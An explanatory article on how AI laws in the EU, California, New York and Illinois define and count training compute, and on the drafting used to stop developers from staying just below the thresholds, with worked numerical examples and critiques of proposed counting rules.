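# Anti-avoidance drafting in AI laws triggered by training compute

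## What is a compute threshold, and what counts as avoiding one?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty, or a legal presumption, applies to an AI model and its developer. The European Union has one in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. A developer who can do much the same work while keeping the counted compute below the threshold escapes the duties. Legislators try to prevent this through anti-avoidance drafting. They can add separate training runs together, extend the rules to models built from other models, let a regulator bring in a model that falls below the threshold, or disregard arrangements meant to get around the rule. Tax authorities have dealt with the same problem for far longer.

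### What training compute measures

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights through arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into a model. Legislators write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. The US state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer's operations would still count if it switched to whole-number arithmetic. The EU text mentions only floating-point operations.

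Developers use this computation in stages. Pre-training gives the model broad abilities by training it on a huge, general body of data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specially prepared dataset to adapt the model to a field such as mathematics or to make it follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, so that it acquires part of that model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

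The case for regulating by compute rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020 how a model's performance improves predictably as its compute, data and number of parameters grow. Compute can also be estimated before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities, because a developer knows how many chips it will run and for how long. The EU's notification rule depends on this. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. Early estimation also matters in California's SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, aiming for ones that a developer can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

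The link between compute and capability is loose, however. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". They estimate that reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation, may cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Letting a finished model compute for longer over each answer (inference compute) can also substitute for training. Using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient level of inference compute usually cuts training compute by a factor of about 100. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that these figures are rough because the experiments behind them had other aims. But a tenfold saving, if it is real, is as large as the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

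### The thresholds in force or enacted

The current wording of the four laws appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted statute; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315.

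| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | General-purpose model; the figure creates a presumption, which the provider may contest | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Foundation model; fuller duties only above $500 million annual revenue, affiliates included | 1 January 2026 |
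| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | As in California; also, the model's development, deployment or operation must take place at least partly in New York; exemption for academic research | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Foundation model; fuller duties only above $500 million annual revenue, affiliates included | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and independent audits from 1 January 2028 |

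SB 53's effective date comes from California's default rule for new statutes. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In the three states, the number is part of the definition, so a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a "frontier model", whatever it can do. In the EU, a general-purpose model becomes a "model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. Its provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market) can rebut the presumption by showing that the model lacks such capabilities. A model below 10^25 FLOP isn't presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but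 it may still have them. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore starts out inside the strictest EU class and outside all three state laws.

The duties differ too. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the states, reaching the compute threshold alone brings lighter duties. According to a committee analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill requires a high-level transparency report from developers who only reach the compute threshold, and a published safety framework from those who also have more than $500 million in revenue. Both groups must report critical safety incidents.

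No delegated act had changed the EU threshold by the summer of 2026. Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to adopt such an act, a regulation made under powers the legislature has given it, when technical progress makes a new threshold necessary. The text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which the Commission's site still displayed in late November, keeps 10^25. The Digital Omnibus, the Act's first substantive amendment, entered into force that day and left the rules on general-purpose models to apply as planned, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that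 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

Two earlier American thresholds are not in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 instructed the Department of Commerce to require reports from developers of the largest models, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations until the department defined its own. Pistillo and Villalobos counted no known models above that threshold at the end of 2024, and about twenty above the EU's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, questioning whether the trigger should be cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks.

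The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed had a similar pair of tests, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The March 2026 amendment dropped the cost test and, for the fuller duties, replaced it with the California revenue test. This probably made the law harder to avoid. When a model has to exceed both figures, a developer can escape by staying under either, and the cost of a training run depends on prices that the developer can negotiate or allocate. A group's annual revenue is much harder to shrink to escape a reporting duty.

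### Evasion, avoidance and choice

Suppose a developer wants a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth more than the state laws' threshold. If it trains the model and files nothing, or alters its logs to show 9 × 10^25, it breaks the law. This is evasion, and the remedy is inspection and penalties. In New York, for example, a developer with enough revenue to be covered that operates such a model without filing the required disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is late, plus anything the attorney general recovers in court.

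Suppose instead that a friendly company performs the first 8 × 10^25 operations and hands over the weights, and the developer performs the remaining 4 × 10^25. Both record their compute accurately and hide nothing, and whether the law applies depends on whether its wording requires the two amounts to be added together. This is avoidance, which means arranging one's affairs within the letter of a rule so that the rule does not apply.

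The developer may also conclude that a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is good enough, and stop there. The law allows this. California's legislature knowingly left smaller companies out of SB 53, declaring that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that new legislation may be needed then.

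Training logs can look the same whether a developer avoided the threshold or simply chose to train a smaller model. If the threshold is a proxy for capability, a developer avoids it by lowering the compute count while keeping the capability, not by training less and accepting a weaker model. This test would also cover an engineer who discovers a training method that needs half the compute, though few people would call that avoidance. The AI Act treats such discoveries as a reason to change the threshold, listing "algorithmic improvements" among the grounds in Article 51(3). In California, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 tried to cover the resulting models by including any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later dropped the wording, which would have required developers to forecast benchmark results before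 training and would have covered smaller and smaller models as methods improved.

Sandra Wachter, a law scholar at Oxford, made the best-known version of this complaint in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024). In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she argued that a fixed FLOP threshold gives providers an incentive to optimise their models to fall under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". She was writing about the EU Act, but her criticism seems to apply more strongly to the later state laws. In the EU, a model below the threshold avoids only a presumption and can still qualify on capability, although the Commission then has to find the evidence itself. In California, New York and Illinois, a model below the threshold is not covered, whatever its capabilities.

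Wachter writes about incentives, and Pistillo and Villalobos about what developers could do. The strength of the incentive depends on what a developer gives up by staying below the threshold. California's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and a company that sells its best model worldwide is unlikely to accept a worse one to avoid a transparency report. The incentive is stronger if the company can stay below without losing any capability, by moving computing operations to a stage, company or model that the counting rule leaves out. The wording of the counting rule therefore matters more than where the threshold is set.

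### The parts of a threshold rule that a developer can manipulate

To compare a model's training compute with a threshold, someone has to decide which operations to count, whose operations they are, what makes up one model, and when the count starts and stops. Each decision gives a developer a possible way to avoid the threshold.

Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer who has a model below the threshold and more compute to use. Training a larger model from scratch would cross the threshold, but using the same compute to fine-tune the existing model might not. The usual remedy is an aggregation rule, which adds up the compute from several runs, stages or companies before the total is compared with the threshold. All three state laws have an aggregation rule that names fine-tuning and reinforcement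 learning, and the EU's word "cumulative" has the same function.

The friendly company in the example above exploits uncertainty about which company the computing operations belong to. The states' aggregation rule covers later modifications that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether that wording applies when the weights have changed hands. A wealthy group could similarly try to avoid a revenue threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales, so all three states count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

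A developer can also dispute what counts as one model. It might train a very large model, keep it in-house, and release only a small one distilled from it, whose own training took little compute. Derivative-model rules address this by tying the new model's status, at least in part, to the model it came from. The Commission's guidelines do this for the basic class of general-purpose models, for which the indicative threshold is only 10^23 FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports that a smaller variant stays in the class if the larger model behind it met the test.

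Training has no natural end, so a developer could release a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and keep training it afterwards, or argue that an unfinished run does not yet count. California and New York address unfinished runs by covering a developer who "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer omits those words and covers a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a model with computing power that meets the specification. The states' aggregation rule covers computation after release, since it extends to "any subsequent" modification of the kinds it lists.

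Two other techniques apply even when an honest count falls below the threshold. The first is designation, in which a regulator decides that a particular model or company falls under the rules. The AI Act gives the Commission that power for models whose capabilities or impact equal those of models with systemic risk. The second is a purpose clause, familiar from tax law, which applies when avoiding the rule was the purpose, or a main purpose, of an arrangement. None of the definitions in the four AI laws depends on why a developer stayed below the threshold. Both techniques fit poorly with California's aims for its definitions, which were that coverage should be simple to determine early and that outsiders should be able to verify it. A developer cannot be sure before training that a regulator won't designate its model, and outsiders can estimate a company's compute from its chips and electricity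 but have no comparable way to estimate its motives.

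## Which computation counts towards the threshold?

Developing a modern model takes more computation than one long pre-training run. The developer may also have trained it on text generated by another model, started from existing weights, scored its answers with a separate model, and run failed experiments. Whether the model passes 10^25 FLOP in the EU, or 10^26 operations in California, depends on which of these computations the law counts. The European Commission has published fairly detailed instructions on what to count, while California, New York and Illinois each cover it in one sentence.

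### "Cumulative" in the EU Act

Article 51(2) refers to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", but no article defines "cumulative". Recital 111, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble, explains the term. Recitals guide courts in interpreting an EU law but cannot create duties on their own. According to *Recital 111* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the Act, the total includes computation used across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is model-produced data that developers use for training.

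A developer could dispute whether this wording covers two kinds of training. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests is meant to restrain it, so perhaps this fine-tuning isn't "intended to enhance" anything. And training that continues after release may not count as happening before deployment.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave little room for either argument. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In an annex on training compute, the Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular anything that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. Safety fine-tuning updates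 parameters, so it counts. The words "will contribute" cover training that the provider has planned but not started.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's FAQ, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as development of the same model. If a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 2 × 10^24, the Commission would therefore count 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It is less clear how to count when a provider develops two products separately from one pre-training run. If the products are one model, the fine-tuning of both might count towards one total. But the general rule in the annex suggests separate totals, because fine-tuning one product adds nothing to the capabilities of the other.

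The European Commission may amend or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and the market change. At the start of May 2026, the guidelines' download page listed no revised version.

This broad count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. To identify general-purpose models under the 10^23 FLOP test, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

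### What the Commission counts

A model processes text in a forward pass, which runs the input through the weights to produce an output. In training, this is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Generating text takes only forward passes, so a count limited to parameter updates would leave out the computation used to generate training data, which can be much larger than the computation used to train on it.

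*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training would capture less than 0.2% of the computation.

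The annex requires providers to count the forward passes that generate synthetic data, including data they later discard, if the data are not publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute for generating all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10, as well as the compute for training on those 10. The same rule probably covers the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, although the annex does not mention them explicitly.

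A provider must also count the compute that trained existing weights when it merges several models by averaging their weights, or uses an existing model's weights as the starting point for a new one (weight initialisation). Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each thus produces a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities, although neither original reached the threshold. Erben and colleagues had warned that the compute of merged models adds up while their capabilities do not rise in proportion, and that some providers routinely merge parallel branches of a training run. The Commission's rule does overcount, but if it excluded the compute spent on old weights, a provider could reset its count to zero by calling the next stage of training a new model.

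The paragraph on reused weights contains no condition about who trained them. A separate one-third rule determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.

### What the Commission leaves out

The annex also has a list of computation that providers need not count, which the Commission says may change as technology evolves:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
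- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, such as research into more efficient training, or failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
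- recalculating intermediate results that the developer deleted to save memory.

Most of these exclusions make sense if the aim is to estimate capability. Evaluating a model does not make it more capable, and a developer's general research benefits every later model, so counting the research compute towards any one of them would be arbitrary. But three of the exclusions could help a developer stay under the threshold.

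A provider could avoid counting the compute used to generate synthetic data by publishing the data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because they are hard to tell apart from other public data. That reason hardly applies to a provider's own dataset, but the exclusion's wording covers public synthetic data regardless of who made them or why they became public. Competitors could train on the published data, though a provider would only need to publish enough to get under the threshold. A court might also refuse to follow the Commission, because recital 111 lists synthetic data generation without distinguishing public from private data.

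Discarded samples count towards the threshold and failed experiments don't, but the two are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a provider generates data in ten rounds, adjusting its method each time, and trains only on the last round. The first nine could be failed experiments that people learned from, or the rejected part of one long search for good data. The annex does not specify which description applies, so a provider that expects to be near the threshold can organise its work to fit the more favourable one.

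Distillation reduces the counted compute the most. If a provider trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house and uses it to teach a smaller one, the smaller model's count includes the compute used to generate the teaching material but none of the 5 × 10^25. The AI Act Service Desk confirms this reading. The rules on derivative models determine whether the smaller model inherits any legal status from the larger one.

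Erben and colleagues proposed instead to count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself would count, because they were useful mainly for training that version of the program. A dataset that any developer could reuse would not count, even if it was private. The Commission's distinction between public and private data is easier to check from outside, but a provider can change how a dataset is classified by publishing it. It would be harder for a provider to turn a model's games against itself into a general dataset.

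### A worked example

Suppose a provider spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 2.5 × 10^24 on later training. It also spends 2 × 10^24 on generating 100 equally costly samples for the later training, of which it keeps 10 and publishes none. (A real provider would generate millions, but the proportions would work in the same way.) The total depends on how the samples are treated:

| Treatment of the samples | Generation compute counted | Total |
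|---|---|---|
| All 100 count, as the annex requires | 2 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| The provider classes 50 of the discarded samples as a failed experiment | 1 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Only the 10 kept samples count | 2 × 10^23 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| The provider publishes the samples | none | 8.5 × 10^24 |

Only the first total is above 10^25. A provider that counted just the 10 kept samples would contradict the Commission's example. Classing 50 of the samples as a failed experiment would be false if they came from the same process as the other 50, and that would be closer to evasion than avoidance. Publishing the samples, however, would involve no false statement. It would fit the wording of the exclusion and leave the model's weights and abilities unchanged.

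The generation compute in this example is 19% of the total, just below another cutoff that Erben and colleagues suggested. They would have let providers leave out of their detailed tracking any operations that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked for them. The Commission did not include such an exemption in its annex. If it had, this provider could have reported 8.5 × 10^24 without publishing anything.

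### Estimates and the 30% margin

Providers estimate their compute, and the annex describes two ways of doing it. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed they reached. The Commission applies this formula to an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

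The architecture-based method starts from the model. For large language models of the usual design, the annex gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

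Providers may use either method, or another one, if in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this because providers often have to estimate before training is complete. A model's true total may therefore be up to 1.3 times the reported figure. Any report above about 7.7 × 10^24 is consistent with a model that has crossed the 10^25 threshold, and a report just under 10^25 is consistent with a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25.

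The margin does not raise the threshold, which is fixed in the Act and refers to the computation a provider actually used. A provider that calculates 1.04 × 10^25 may not then subtract the margin, because the reduced figure would no longer be its best judgement. It must also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty, so such a deduction should be visible in its records. A provider can still lower its estimate by choosing between defensible assumptions, and utilisation probably gives it the most leeway. If it assumes 40% when the true average was 52%, it will report 8.0 × 10^24 instead of 1.04 × 10^25, with nothing else changed.

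The choice of method can matter even more. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, more than the margin allows. The guidelines require only one estimate from a provider, but Erben and colleagues recommended reporting both, with their geometric mean deciding whether a model is over the threshold. If one method gave 8.0 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24 and the model would still be under the threshold, but the regulator would have seen the higher figure and could have asked about it.

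A provider using the hardware-based method may also subtract operations on the excluded list, since the hardware total includes them. Recalculating a full forward pass to save memory adds about a third to the training compute. If the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in such a run, the provider could subtract roughly 3 × 10^24, leaving 9 × 10^24. This deduction is legitimate because the repeated operations add nothing to the model, but it can bring a model below the threshold, and a regulator would have to understand the training code to check it. The annex does require providers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so they can't give less weight to low-precision arithmetic, which modern chips perform faster.

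### The American formula

SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts computing for both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. New York and Illinois follow the same pattern.

If every figure in the worked example were ten times as large, pre-training would take 6 × 10^25 operations, later training 2.5 × 10^25 and generating the samples 2 × 10^25. SB 53 clearly covers the first two, which add up to 8.5 × 10^25. The model is above 10^26 only if generating the samples counts, and the statute does not mention synthetic data. A court could decide that generating data for reinforcement learning is computing for reinforcement learning, since the formula lists what the total includes without ruling out other items. But a developer could answer that California's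 legislators left synthetic data generation out of their list, more than a year after the EU had named it in recital 111. The argument for counting seems strongest for attempts that a model generates and learns from within a single reinforcement learning run, and weakest for a dataset that the developer prepared months earlier with a different model.

The state formula has an advantage over the EU's because the statute itself covers reinforcement learning and training after release, whereas in the EU their inclusion depends on non-binding guidelines. But the statute has no estimation method, error margin or rule on merged models, and it does not define "material". The vagueness of that word has limited effect, because a modification that takes little compute will rarely decide whether a model is over the threshold.

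Earlier American texts left larger gaps. Executive Order 14110 had no counting rule, and the Department of Commerce had not supplied one by the end of 2024, a few weeks before President Trump revoked the order. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a rule for fine-tuning, but as Pistillo and Villalobos read it, fine-tuning would have counted only if the starting model was above 10^26 operations. On that reading, a developer could have started from a model trained with 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with any amount of compute, none of which would have counted. SB 53's formula closes that gap.

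### Should all fine-tuning count?

Pistillo and Villalobos think a fully cumulative count is too broad. They accept that heavy fine-tuning can be retraining under another name. But fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training and rarely changes a model's general abilities. It is also extremely common: at the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the compute that trained the original model, whether in one round or several rounds combined.

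The 15% comes from a scaling law in the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The law concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In the form that Pistillo and Villalobos use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1%, so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be 95% confident that it is real. Reducing loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

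The 15% figure is an estimate of the smallest detectable change and has no direct connection with danger. It also depends heavily on how noisy the measurements are, and with a standard deviation of 0.5% the same calculation gives about 7%. The calculation also assumes that compute spent on fine-tuning has the same effect as more pre-training, which isn't always true. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues report that a small model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 45% to 68% after specialised fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original compute.

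The paper's illustration of the rule does not work either. Pistillo and Villalobos write that, with a 15% rule for fine-tuning, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But adding 15% to such a model brings it to only about 1.7 × 10^25. To reach 10^26, the developer would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the original training. A model that receives exactly 15% in fine-tuning crosses the threshold only if it started at about 8.7 × 10^25. Perhaps they were thinking of the fine-tuning itself, since 15% of 10^26 is 1.5 × 10^25. Their claim that the rule would be practical to enforce rests partly on a count of fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25. The mistake does not undermine that claim, because the correct starting point is higher for a model with modest fine-tuning, so the rule would have caught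 fewer developers at the time.

More seriously, the 15% rule would create a new gap just above the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4%, none of the fine-tuning counts. The model stays at 9 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold, although the true total is 1.03 × 10^26. If the fine-tuning uses 1.4 × 10^25 operations, it passes 15%, all of it counts, and the model exceeds the threshold. A developer near the threshold would know exactly how much fine-tuning it could do without any of it counting. The EU and state rules have no such cutoff.

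Tracking compute also looks less burdensome than Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. A developer needs a precise total only if it is near the threshold, and it knows how much compute it has used itself. Nobody has to track the 80,000 versions of Llama to apply a cumulative rule to Meta.

### Reinforcement learning

The question of whether later training counts has become more important since Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, because of reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate, from details Meta published, that supervised fine-tuning of the largest Llama 3 model took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used in pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason step by step mainly through reinforcement learning, they report that training after pre-training took about 20% of the total compute, or a quarter of the pre-training compute. They say they would probably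 not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

The 15% rule would ignore Llama 3's fine-tuning and count DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, which seems sensible. But Erben and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning improved R1's reasoning far more than its 20% share of the compute would suggest, though they warn that R1 is a single example. The *Chinchilla* law cannot show this gain, because it tracks how well a model predicts text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards good answers. All the laws that count reinforcement learning count one of its operations the same as one pre-training operation. If R1 is typical, a developer that moves compute from pre-training into reinforcement learning gets more reasoning ability for each operation the law counts, at least until the returns diminish.

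Erben and colleagues think that a model needs enough pre-training before later training can work well. They cite research that puts a critical size for reasoning across many kinds of task at around 1.6 billion parameters. The largest current models are far bigger, so this limit leaves developers considerable freedom to move computation from pre-training to later training.

### Adjusting the threshold for more efficient methods

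For three other techniques, Pistillo and Villalobos propose to correct for the training compute that a developer saves:

| Technique | Estimated saving | Proposed rule | EU count today | State count today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of an existing model, such as distillation | Up to about 10 times less compute | Threshold of 10^25 in the US and 10^24 in the EU, or coverage whenever the teacher model is above the normal threshold | Generating private training data counts; training the teacher does not | Not mentioned |
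| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Threshold of 5 × 10^25 in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 | The original weights' compute counts; no adjustment for the saving | Probably counts as a material modification; no adjustment for the saving |
| More inference compute | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it | Not counted | Not counted |

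The evidence for the factor of ten for model reuse is thin. Some of it concerns size rather than compute, such as TinyBERT, a distilled language model 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and a smaller model isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. Some concerns kickstarting, in which a reinforcement learning program learns from programs that have already mastered the task. Kickstarting matched ordinary training in 9.58 times fewer steps. In Pistillo and Villalobos's comparison of distilled and ordinary language models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

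A lower threshold for reused models would also require a definition of reuse. The web now contains a lot of text written by models, so almost any new language model learns something from the outputs of older ones. Unless the definition excluded this, the tenfold reduction would apply to nearly every new language model and become, in effect, a new general threshold. The Commission faced the same problem when it excluded public synthetic data from the count. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that the burden is manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, but they expect the number using these reuse techniques could grow quickly. Their alternative is to cover the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which needs no conversion factor.

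Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model, which learns faster because part of it already works. A developer could use it to stay under a threshold in two ways. The first relies on the law counting the two rounds of training separately, which the EU's rule on weight initialisation prevents and the state formula probably does too. The second relies on the saving in compute, if the expanded model matches one whose training from scratch would exceed the threshold. The highest estimate of this saving, 76%, comes from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved only 39% and 60% on two small language models, so the 76% figure is a weak basis for cutting the American threshold to a fifth.

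Expansion is an efficient way of training, like a better algorithm or cleaner data, and the AI Act deals with such gains by revising the threshold for everyone. Setting a special threshold for each new technique would mean constantly adding more, and each definition would encourage developers to use methods that fell just outside it. Erben and colleagues make a similar point about detailed counting rules in general, and add that thresholds already push developers towards methods that use less compute.

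### Inference compute

None of the laws counts inference compute, although developers can substitute it for training compute to some extent. The simplest method is to have the model write many answers to a question and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment on mathematics problems in which ten times more answers helped about as much as five times more training compute. In another, on programming tasks, a thousand times more answers helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. They report that in most fields the benefit levels off once inference reaches 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount. In mathematics and programming it continues, and 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

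They propose to convert the surplus into training compute. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, for which about 10^11 FLOP per request would be efficient, and runs it with 10^15 instead. They equate this with a hundredfold increase in training and arrive at 10^26, far above the EU threshold. (They describe the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, when it is four. The conclusion may still hold, since the benefit levels off at about that point.)

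The exchange rates come largely from a 2023 analysis, done before companies began to sell models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example, and Pistillo and Villalobos mention it as a sign that the technique may become more important. Erben and colleagues (2025) list inference compute among the reasons the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. In these models, training and inference compute work together, because reinforcement learning makes the long reasoning useful. An exchange rate based on picking the best of many answers may therefore understate how much extra inference can improve them.

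Even with a reliable exchange rate, the proposal would be awkward to apply. Developers set the amount of inference compute per request after training, may change it from week to week, and often let customers choose it. The same weights could therefore be above the threshold at one setting and below it at another. Providers in the EU are supposed to estimate their total before a large pre-training run begins, and they could not include an amount that depends on later product decisions. A developer that publishes the weights no longer controls the amount.

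Cost limits how far a developer can use this route to avoid a threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, because every request becomes more expensive. This strongly deters a company with millions of users, but is less of a deterrent to a user who needs a single very good answer. One such answer might be enough for a dangerous use of a model.

Inference counts towards the EU threshold when its output becomes training data. A provider that uses a lot of compute to generate excellent answers with a model, and then trains on those answers in private, must count the forward passes that produced them. Read literally, the annex also covers answers that the provider first generated for paying customers and later reused for training, and perhaps the many others it looked through and rejected. The Commission can hardly have meant providers to count a large part of their customer traffic as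 training compute, but the annex has no exception for it.

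## When are several companies counted as one developer?

Several companies may have had a part in a model that is above a threshold. One may own the chips, another may employ the engineers and a third may sell the model. The EU Act assigns the duties to the company that puts the model on the market. The state laws assign them to the company that trained it, and impose the heavier duties only if that developer's group has enough revenue.

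### Providers, contractors and consortia in the EU

To be a provider under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, a company must market the model under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The definition has no revenue test and does not mention company groups. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if company B develops a model on behalf of company A, and A places it on the market, A is the provider. A company therefore can't avoid a provider's duties by hiring someone else to do the training.

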